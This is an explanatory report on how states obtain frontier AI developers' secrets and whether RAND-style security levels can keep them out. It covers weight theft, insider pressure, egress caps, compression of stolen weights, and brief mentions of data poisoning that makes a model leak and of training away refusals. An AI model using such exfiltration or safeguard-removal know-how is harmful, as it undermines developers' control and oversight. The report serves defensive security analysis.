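# How governments gain access to sensitive AI development, and whether the secrets can be kept

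## What AI developers keep secret and how a state can learn it

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. States take an unusual interest in their trade secrets because the models that write software and answer questions can also find flaws in computer systems, help with weapons research and speed up the building of better models. A state may want to run such a model, build its own, or only know what a company will soon be able to do.

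How a state can learn a developer's secrets depends largely on whether it is the developer's home government or a foreign one. The home government is the one whose law governs the company, which for OpenAI is the United States government, and all other governments are foreign.

### The secrets

The most expensive secret is the model itself. A developer trains a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, given computers, some skill and the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models,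 while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

Weights are stored on servers in data centres. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies most serious about security. By February 2026 Anthropic required a second employee to approve each request for access. It also limited how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying a multi-terabyte file takes longer and is easier to notice.

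Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, for instance by teaching it from people's ratings of its answers. A third group makes a finished model run faster or reason better. Insights can substitute for hardware. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

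Insights are harder to guard than weights. An insight may be a tuning trick that fits into a few sentences, or a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. Its importance doesn't depend on its size. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away in a conversation at a party. The same method can also exist as code on a laptop, as a design document, on a slide for management and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and engineers often have to know a method to apply it.

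Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's ratings. A rival that had learned the method before it was published would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new model. A state with a large AI industry may therefore value insights more than any single set of weights, while a state without one would get more from the weights.

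Training data is bulky. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4 was trained on more than ten terabytes of it. It is also less secret, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a state can often use the same sources. How a developer selects and cleans the data is a more valuable secret, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count as an algorithmic insight.

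The capabilities of an unreleased model are a secret that someone can pass on in one sentence. Developers often use unreleased models in-house, a practice called internal deployment. In February 2026 Anthropic published an inventory of its models and judged that none of its internal ones surpassed the best model it was selling. By August it had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, the top of its range, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Even the developer may not know everything such a model can do. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

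Other in-house models include versions without the usual safeguards, and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Outsiders see less of these than of any other models, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay. Inside the company, many people probably know something of what a heavily used model can do, because they work with it, while fewer know the results of tests on dangerous abilities.

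The remaining secrets are plans, such as release dates, purchases of computing power and negotiations with customers. Companies keep these in ordinary office documents, which they tend to guard less closely than weights. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly accessible data store. The files included details of a private summit for chief executives and an apparent draft announcement of a new model.

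### Knowledge, use and possession

A state can have three degrees of access to an AI system. Knowledge means knowing what the system can do, use means being able to run it, and possession means having a copy.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, seeks knowledge about them. Under agreements announced in May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Its testers also have use of a model while they test it, but the government keeps only an assessment afterwards.

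A government can use a model without holding its weights and without the developer seeing how it is used. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude with fewer refusals for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and everyone who works with it needs at least a Secret clearance. As of February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor what they did with it. People can also use a model illicitly without having its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors who ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with an improperly obtained access key, though nobody took its weights.

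There are few public examples of possession. In the closest one, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that a government supercomputer named Venado had begun running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. OpenAI says researchers across the nuclear weapons laboratories share the deployment. To run the model, the government's machine needs access to a copy of its weights. The government still lacks full possession if staff can run that copy but cannot extract it and take it elsewhere.

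A developer can cut off access to its service, but it cannot take back a copy of the model's weights. Its safeguards also don't constrain someone who has a copy. Nevo pointed out that monitoring covers only the developer's own service, and that whoever holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Four routes to a secret

The easiest way for a state to learn about AI models is from the developers themselves. They publish a good deal, as Anthropic did about Model 2, and a government can privately ask for more. By May 2026 all five major US developers were giving the Commerce Department early access to unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated agreements from 2024.

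An executive order of June 2026 set up another channel. It directs officials to set a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications and protects government systems, decides whether each model is covered. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to a covered model but do not have to. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), says the order expressly creates no power to demand licences or prior approval.

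A state can also buy access to a model or partner with its developer. Claude Gov and the arrangement at Los Alamos both came about this way. Such deals let the state use a model, and occasionally give it something close to possession. They don't necessarily give it the developer's insights, because a customer can run a model without learning how it was built.

A government needs jurisdiction over a developer to compel it by law, so this method is mainly available to the developer's home government. But a government can also compel foreign companies that keep offices, staff or servers in its country. Nevo described Chinese rules that require any organisation with a presence in China to report the software flaws it discovers to the government, which passes them on to its hackers.

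That leaves covert collection, which takes several forms:

- Human sources are people in or near the company who pass on what they know, whether for money, under threat, out of conviction or by talking too freely. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked this as the gravest threat to insights.
- Interception captures messages and calls on their way between people or machines. It suits insights and plans, which are small enough to turn up in conversation.
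- Hacking means breaking into computers to copy what they hold. It is the likeliest way to take weights, which no one can memorise.
- Satellite imagery shows data centres and their power supply. From these an analyst can estimate how much computing a developer has, but not what its models have learned.
- Open sources are papers, job advertisements, company filings and files that someone has left exposed. The material is there for anyone to read, and the agency conceals only its interest in it.

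A home government can use all four routes, within whatever limits its own law sets on spying. A foreign government can read what a developer publishes and buy what it sells to the public, but it mostly has to spy to learn the rest. Friendly states seem to be a partial exception. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the UK government's AI Security Institute corroborated the advance in hacking ability shown by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the company had given that model only a limited release.

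Studies of AI security focus mostly on foreign spies. RAND's 2024 analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal model weights without being noticed. It also warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations.

### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Whether spying succeeds depends on how much the spy invests and how well the developer has prepared. RAND's 2024 study introduced a scale for each. Operational capacity (OC) describes an attack by its staff, time and budget, and security level (SL) describes a defence by the attacks it should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied both scales to insights.

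| Level | Attack (operational capacity) | Defence (security level) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | OC2: one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million; also insiders, who have less money but more access | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
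| 4 | OC4: 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The OC scale grades operations, not countries. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5, so the risk to a developer depends partly on how highly a foreign agency prioritizes it. RAND also claims less for SL5 than for SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks at its level, whereas for an SL5 system that claim need only be plausible.

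Estimates put developers' security below the level meant to withstand states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places it at roughly SL3. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* noted that Google claimed alignment with SL2 in its documentation for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model. In February 2026, Anthropic said its protections were not meant to withstand state programmes that specifically target it.

People who accept these estimates draw four different conclusions from them. One is that a determined state will gain access whatever a developer does, and some of the experts RAND interviewed said that no physically possible defense would stop the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think private developers can keep their secrets, at least in large part, though the highest levels of secrecy would disrupt daily work and might require government help. Some argue that secrecy hardly matters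 to a home government, since it need not spy on companies that let it in. Others fear that a developer could keep its best model in-house and hide a breakthrough even from its own government.

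## The case that a determined state will get in

People who think developers cannot keep a determined state out mostly have foreign governments in mind, especially China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In one of them, "Lock Down the Labs", he wrote that US developers were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He said a spy hardly needed an operation and could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He expected developers to leak the most important breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

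Aschenbrenner worried more about insights than weights, at least at first. He argued that China would gain little from a copy of GPT-4, but that the methods developers were working on in 2024 would go into later models. Weights would become decisive once a model could automate AI research, because a thief could put it to work at once and catch up from far behind. AI companies now report that AI speeds up their own research, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

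*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the boldest claim: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, wrote it after spending a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, and researchers and executives at AI companies. They thought other powers had probably got in too. They also argued that China might know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government did, since US agencies do not spy on American companies. That comparison is weaker now that the Commerce Department tests unreleased models.

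Aschenbrenner called the secrets "defensible", but thought that protection against an all-out Chinese effort would "only be possible with government help". A security expert had told him that if China made stealing the weights of an AGI system its top priority, it would probably succeed even after a private crash programme to improve security. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below ten per cent.

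Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more guarded. They think protecting insights at SL4 or SL5 might take government help, but call the problem "not intractable". The RAND researchers who defined the security levels for weights have since written an essay for the think tank IFP proposing a national sprint to reach SL5, so they evidently believe it is achievable. RAND's work therefore supports the claim that a private company may fail on its own, but not the claim that every defence must fail.

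### Why the attacker has the advantage

A developer has to block every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques for stealing insights, from bribery to tampering with hardware. If a developer had a 95% chance of blocking each technique, independently of the others, an attacker who tried all 44 would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^44). The experts RAND consulted thought even amateurs could manage several of the techniques, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems.

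This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, however, because real operations usually have to combine several techniques in sequence. If a theft takes four steps and each works half the time, one attempt succeeds about 6% of the time, and the defender could notice at any step. A state can try again, but a failed attempt may alert the developer.

People are the hardest weakness to fix. Sella Nevo gave an example in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Aschenbrenner thought thousands of people had access to the most important insights. With 1,000 people, a company would need 99.9% confidence in each to get about the same odds. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, and the confidence levels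 are also assumptions.

A state can also pressure people who would never volunteer. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese services pressure people with relatives or property in China, including some US citizens. The pressure starts with small penalties, such as worse healthcare for a relative, and can rise to confiscation or imprisonment. A senior researcher said that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. China could therefore try to pressure many researchers, but Harris and Harris do not say how many have given in.

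Developers also depend on suppliers they cannot fully check. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, according to Harris and Harris. These small chips oversee a server's hardware and keep running when the server is off. Software suppliers add to the risk. Russian hackers corrupted the updates of one company, SolarWinds, which gave them hidden access to 18,000 organisations, and nobody caught them for about 14 months. Nevo considers the software and hardware used for machine learning less secure than most, partly because the industry is in a hurry.

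Insights can leak through conversation, without any hacking, so limiting how fast data leaves a server can't fully protect them. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

Finally, an intelligence service can wait. It can place someone in a job and let them do honest work for years. It can collect software flaws that nobody else has found, or break into the channels through which researchers report new ones, which Nevo said would give it a continuous supply. Defenders need time too. An expert who works with developers told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years to put in place. But some insights lose their value within weeks, so an agency that takes three years to get in will have missed much of what it was after.

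These steps make a good case that a leading cyber power could get many of a developer's secrets if it made them a top priority. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think using commercial products and standard practices to defend internet-connected systems against states is impossible for now. That judgment does not cover developers that use isolated systems or better tools. Success also depends on how much the state wants the secret, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was probably not yet making its most extreme efforts against AI companies.

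### What leaked insights are worth

RAND's figure for algorithmic progress is that the necessary computing power (compute) halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times in one year and eight times in two. A state that was two years behind and then obtained everything it had missed could do with 10,000 chips roughly what would otherwise take 80,000. For comparison, Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold.

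The rate is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which estimated that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over two years, halving at those rates is equivalent to having between 3 and 40 times the compute.

Newer estimates disagree even more. In October 2026 Tadepalli pooled four measures of efficiency and got a rate of about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds only 1.6 times.

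| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size (Gundlach) | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| Pool of four measures (Tadepalli) | 2.5× | 6× |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | 2.8× | 8× |
| Best guess for all training (Epoch AI) | 10× | 100× |
| Catching up with existing models (MIRI) | 16× to 60× | 256× to 3,600× |

The largest figures are the least useful for judging the value of espionage. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. A rival can get some of that through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a model that anyone can pay to use. It can also buy or produce better data of its own, and a spy would add little to either effort.

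Even the figure of eight rests on several assumptions, including that the insights were secret. For most of the period from 2012 to 2023, developers published their main advances, so a thief would have gained much less than the trend suggests. Aschenbrenner replies that the leading companies have since stopped publishing, and that rivals will fall further behind unless the secrets leak. The calculation also assumes that the thief would not have found the same methods itself. Harris and Harris credit the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient. They cite this to show how valuable a compact idea can be, but it also shows that a Chinese company can develop such ideas without stealing them.

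The most important assumption is that the thief can use what it steals. The value of an insight may depend on how many chips the thief has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models with and without particular innovations. They found that the total gain over the period, which the 2024 study had put at 22,000 times, could be as little as 20 times for small training runs. Most of the gain in large runs came from moving to the transformer and from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from. Their experiments were small, so they had to extrapolate a long way to the scale of commercial models. If the pattern holds, leaked insights are worth most to a state that already has large data centres.

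Google's researchers published both of those changes, so the historical rate mostly measures what the whole field learned openly. Two years of leaks would be worth an eightfold gain only if progress continued at that rate and nearly all of it stayed secret.

### What stands behind the claim of penetration

A company counts as "penetrated" if a foreign agency has a single informant there or if it can copy any model it likes. The claim that all the leading developers are penetrated could therefore be true whether China has obtained very little or a great deal.

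For this claim, Harris and Harris cite a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence, who judged that all the developers were almost certainly "severely penetrated". They do not name the official or give the evidence for this judgement, though some of the evidence may be in passages they blacked out. Perrigo saw a redacted version of their report and wrote in TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House, according to Harris and Harris.

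Much of Harris and Harris's other evidence concerns what a spy could do. A former OpenAI researcher told them of two security flaws that the company had left open for months. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. Harris and Harris infer that China probably knew of the flaws, because even outsiders like themselves had heard about them. Neither they nor the researcher says that anyone exploited the flaws.

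They make the same inference on a larger scale when they write that "we should assume that the Chinese government knows all the algorithmic secrets" of US developers, because the secrets are so easy to steal. This is a sensible rule for planning, since a developer that wrongly believes itself safe stands to lose more than one that is needlessly careful. But they infer this from weak security, and they say they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets.

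Two of their claims concern actual theft. During an investigation from 2022 to early 2024, company insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. Harris and Harris do not say which weights a state took, when, or how the insiders knew. The second claim is more specific. A former senior intelligence official told them of non-public cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and distributed it widely to university students.

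The public cases they cite provide some evidence that insights can be stolen, chiefly the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets, but little evidence about the theft of model weights. They also cite a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, but OpenAI said the emails never reached the employees' corporate accounts (Fortune, 2024). China's government denies that organisations in the country carry out such attacks.

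Later writers have sometimes turned this material into a stronger claim. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights and architectures. His call for more secrecy is notable because he is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does. But his source is Harris and Harris, so his claim is not independent evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, presented his view as an assumption: "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated".

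No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but this is only weak evidence that none has. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and both the thief and the victim have reasons to keep quiet. China's rapid progress doesn't settle whether a theft has happened either. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 model within months, given how fast methods and data improve everywhere, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

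## The case that private developers can keep states out

Those who think private developers can keep states out argue that a developer that starts early and accepts enough inconvenience can make theft so slow and risky that even a well-funded foreign agency will usually fail. Most of the detail comes from two studies, one by RAND on protecting model weights and one by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on protecting insights. For each of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), the studies list the measures that experts regarded as the minimum. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also takes every measure listed for SL1 to SL3. Neither study recommends which level developers should aim for.

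### From good practice to sealed facilities

| Level | Measures for weights | Further measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Logins with a second proof of identity; regular software updates | Software that watches staff computers for intruders |
| SL2 | Storage on servers only, never on laptops; a log of every sensitive action; outside testers | Need-to-know sharing between teams; exit procedures for leavers |
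| SL3 | A few central copies behind restricted software; an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments; separate networks; no personal devices for research |
| SL4 | Isolated machines with a physical limit on outgoing data; a security team of about 100 | No internet connection for the most sensitive systems; prior approval for foreign travel; searches at the exit |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network or tamper-proof hardware; protection equal to that for Top Secret information | Work in secure facilities only; government-standard vetting; possibly housing on site |

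SL1 and SL2 are ordinary good practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. They offer little protection against insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

At SL3 the developer starts to guard against its own staff. Researchers send requests to a program that runs the model and returns only the result, so nobody can simply open the file that holds the weights. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a limit on what the code can output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. The developer screens people with access every six months. Outside testers receive an employee's login and try to use it to steal the weights.

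At SL4 the developer stops trusting ordinary software and hardware, because a state may know of flaws in them that nobody else has found. The developer needs four independent layers of defence, each able to hold if all the others fail, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. Its security team can veto product decisions, and it screens investors who might press it to weaken security.

Protecting insights at SL4 also affects employees' private lives. Staff report relationships that could expose them to pressure and take compulsory holidays so that a stand-in may notice any misuse. The company plants slightly altered versions of its methods so that it can trace a leaked copy to whoever had it. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, though a frontier developer could presumably run its own model inside the secure network. At SL5, staff discuss the most sensitive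 insights only in approved rooms.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment did not exist, such as a tamper-proof module that stores the weights and runs the model but cannot output the weights. However, the study left out any measure that would need novel research, so the remaining work was mostly engineering and construction. This fits the view that secrecy depends on cost and time.

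The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to do some of that work in advance. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, sealed enclaves hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. The group wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It has started with buildings, chips and vetting programmes, because these take years to put in place. Makers of commercial AI chips, for example, do not yet try to protect the chips' contents from someone who can physically attack the hardware. The draft also limits the data leaving an enclave, which may prevent developers from training one model across several sites, as they do now.

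### How the experts arrived at the levels

Both lists are based on expert judgement, not on tests of finished systems. For the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts filled in worksheets that asked which attackers could carry out each technique and which measures would stop it. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and compared the attack and defence scores to find levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments on a draft.

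Of the 44 techniques in the study, 38 come from the earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching people or talking to them. A spy can observe staff from outside or inside the building, read a screen over someone's shoulder, coax an insight out of a researcher, or approach a former employee. The sixth is to tamper with training data so that a model later leaks insights.

The participants rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. A listener needs no special skill to learn a secret from an engineer who says too much at a conference. Much of the risk comes from carelessness, which a company can reduce with training and need-to-know rules long before it reaches SL4.

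Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, while three specialised in attacks through human sources. The study is therefore better evidence of how spies work than of how much secrecy an AI company can operate under.

The experts disagreed most about the higher security levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The experts also disagreed about measures that slow research down. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would be very disruptive, but they disagreed about whether a company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

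Opinions varied even more among the 32 people RAND interviewed for the 2024 study. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including the most capable states. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Nearly everyone agreed about SL1 and SL2, so the lists are least certain at the levels meant to keep states out.

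### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

A developer can count the copies of its weights, keep them in a few buildings and let people use them without reading them, but it can't protect insights this way because researchers have to understand a method to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights if it expects spies to go after the weights. The reverse would make less sense, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

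The main way to protect insights is to compartmentalise them, so that each person or system holds only the part it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team at the company has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and Dr Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data.

- **No protection:** A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it on a laptop.
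- **SL1:** The company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can open the recipe. A thief needs only one employee's account.
- **SL2:** Dr Chen asks a manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary.
- **SL3:** Each compartment has a codeword. Someone on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques themselves. A monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before.
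- **SL4:** Two people have to approve the transfer. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient, and each compartment has its own encryption keys.
- **SL5:** Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. The request goes through administrators, and two people hand over the summary on a storage device.

Compartments limit how much a leak reveals, but they don't make a leak much less likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, each trusted with 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one leaks is about 63%. Splitting the insights among ten compartments of 100 people doesn't change that figure, but it lowers the chance that a particular compartment leaks to about 10%. A state that wants all the insights has to find a source in every compartment.

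Dividing information between teams also slows research. A summary may omit a detail that Dr Chen needs, and AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force and favours strong security, said in the talk *Security* that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. AI tools can also undermine the division, because a coding assistant that reads the whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to another.

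### Capping what leaves the data centre

Model weights are large, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes go out, a hacker cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, even with a method of attack the developer has never heard of.

At 100 megabits a second, a thief needs about 22 hours to send out a one-terabyte file. At 1 megabit a second, the same file takes about 93 days.

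But the thief may not need the whole file. A copy that stores each number less precisely can work almost as well, and part of a model may be useful on its own. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much compression shortens such a theft. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the full file. The table shows how this assumption changes the times.

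| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the file a year (SL4, all connections) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year (SL3, researchers' own code) | 100 years | 10 years |

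The SL5 figure includes data on disks and paper, and several people have to approve each transfer, so it is less generous than it looks. All the times assume that the thief can use the whole allowance unnoticed, but the company's own traffic uses some of it, and a theft that lasts months gives defenders time to spot it.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The amount of disruption depends on what the data centre does. A limit of one megabit a second allows about 125,000 characters of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research group but may be too little for a service with millions of users. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress its answers and set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10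 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

Anthropic already limits outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such a limit with a rule that a server may send a message only in reply to a request. The rule would prevent a hidden program from starting to send data on its own.

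A cap does not protect insights. It also does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so a developer also needs guards and a ban on personal devices. It does little against distillation, because the rival needs only the answers the service already sends to its customers. A thief with a stolen login can also run the model on the company's own machines without copying it. The method relies on dangerous models being large, and RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller ones become dangerous.

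### Holding out for two years

Few defenders of this position claim that a company could keep a determined state out forever. Some use a narrower standard, which roughly matches SL5: an operation that ranked among China's top three hacking efforts of the year should have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. By then the developer will have newer models, and its rivals will probably have matched much of what the old model could do.

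Critics reply that nothing is fully state-proof, and some also reject the narrower claim because they think nobody could protect a file in daily use against such an effort for two years. They also doubt that companies would ever accept the necessary isolation or restrictions on suppliers. A company that finds a measure too disruptive may install a weaker one and treat it as equivalent. Neither side has the data to calculate the odds.

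Even if the estimate is right, it applies to one developer at a time. If five developers each have an 85% chance of holding out, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five hold out is only about 44%. A state that would settle for any leading model can also concentrate on the least protected company. But even the top cyber powers can mount few operations on this scale, and they have other targets.

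### What developers have promised and reached

Developers have promised much less than this. Many publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with such frameworks, including OpenAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

In April 2026, Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to set a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, this standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to Security Level 2 (SL2). The analysis also criticises Google for relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The new standard is stronger than the old one, but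 the added protections do not cover hostile states.

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it restated its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It would pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced that policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that some of its commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, because a developer that stopped alone would fall behind. It also cited the finding that SL5 was not yet possible and would need government help.

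Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections and has to guard against insiders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends SL4 to the industry as a whole. It also recommends that developers guard against everyone in the company, including the chief executive. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still separates such recommendations from the company's own plans. Anthropic's retreat shows that security also means losing ground to competitors, which a single company may be unwilling to accept even if it can afford the equipment.

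Companies say little about the security level they have reached. Google claimed SL2 for a 2025 model, and Anthropic does not claim to withstand a state that targets it. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were far behind. This is an outsider's estimate, but it broadly agrees with the 2026 estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* and with what the companies have said.

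No leading developer therefore appears to have built the defences needed to test this position. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, so both companies are at least exploring SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

### Why strong security may need the home government

The main objection is that a private company may be unable to reach the highest levels of security on its own. The clearest example is staff vetting, where a company can interview a candidate's referees but cannot search secret intelligence files for contacts with foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting, which they call the strongest feasible approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether this would be enough to keep a state out.

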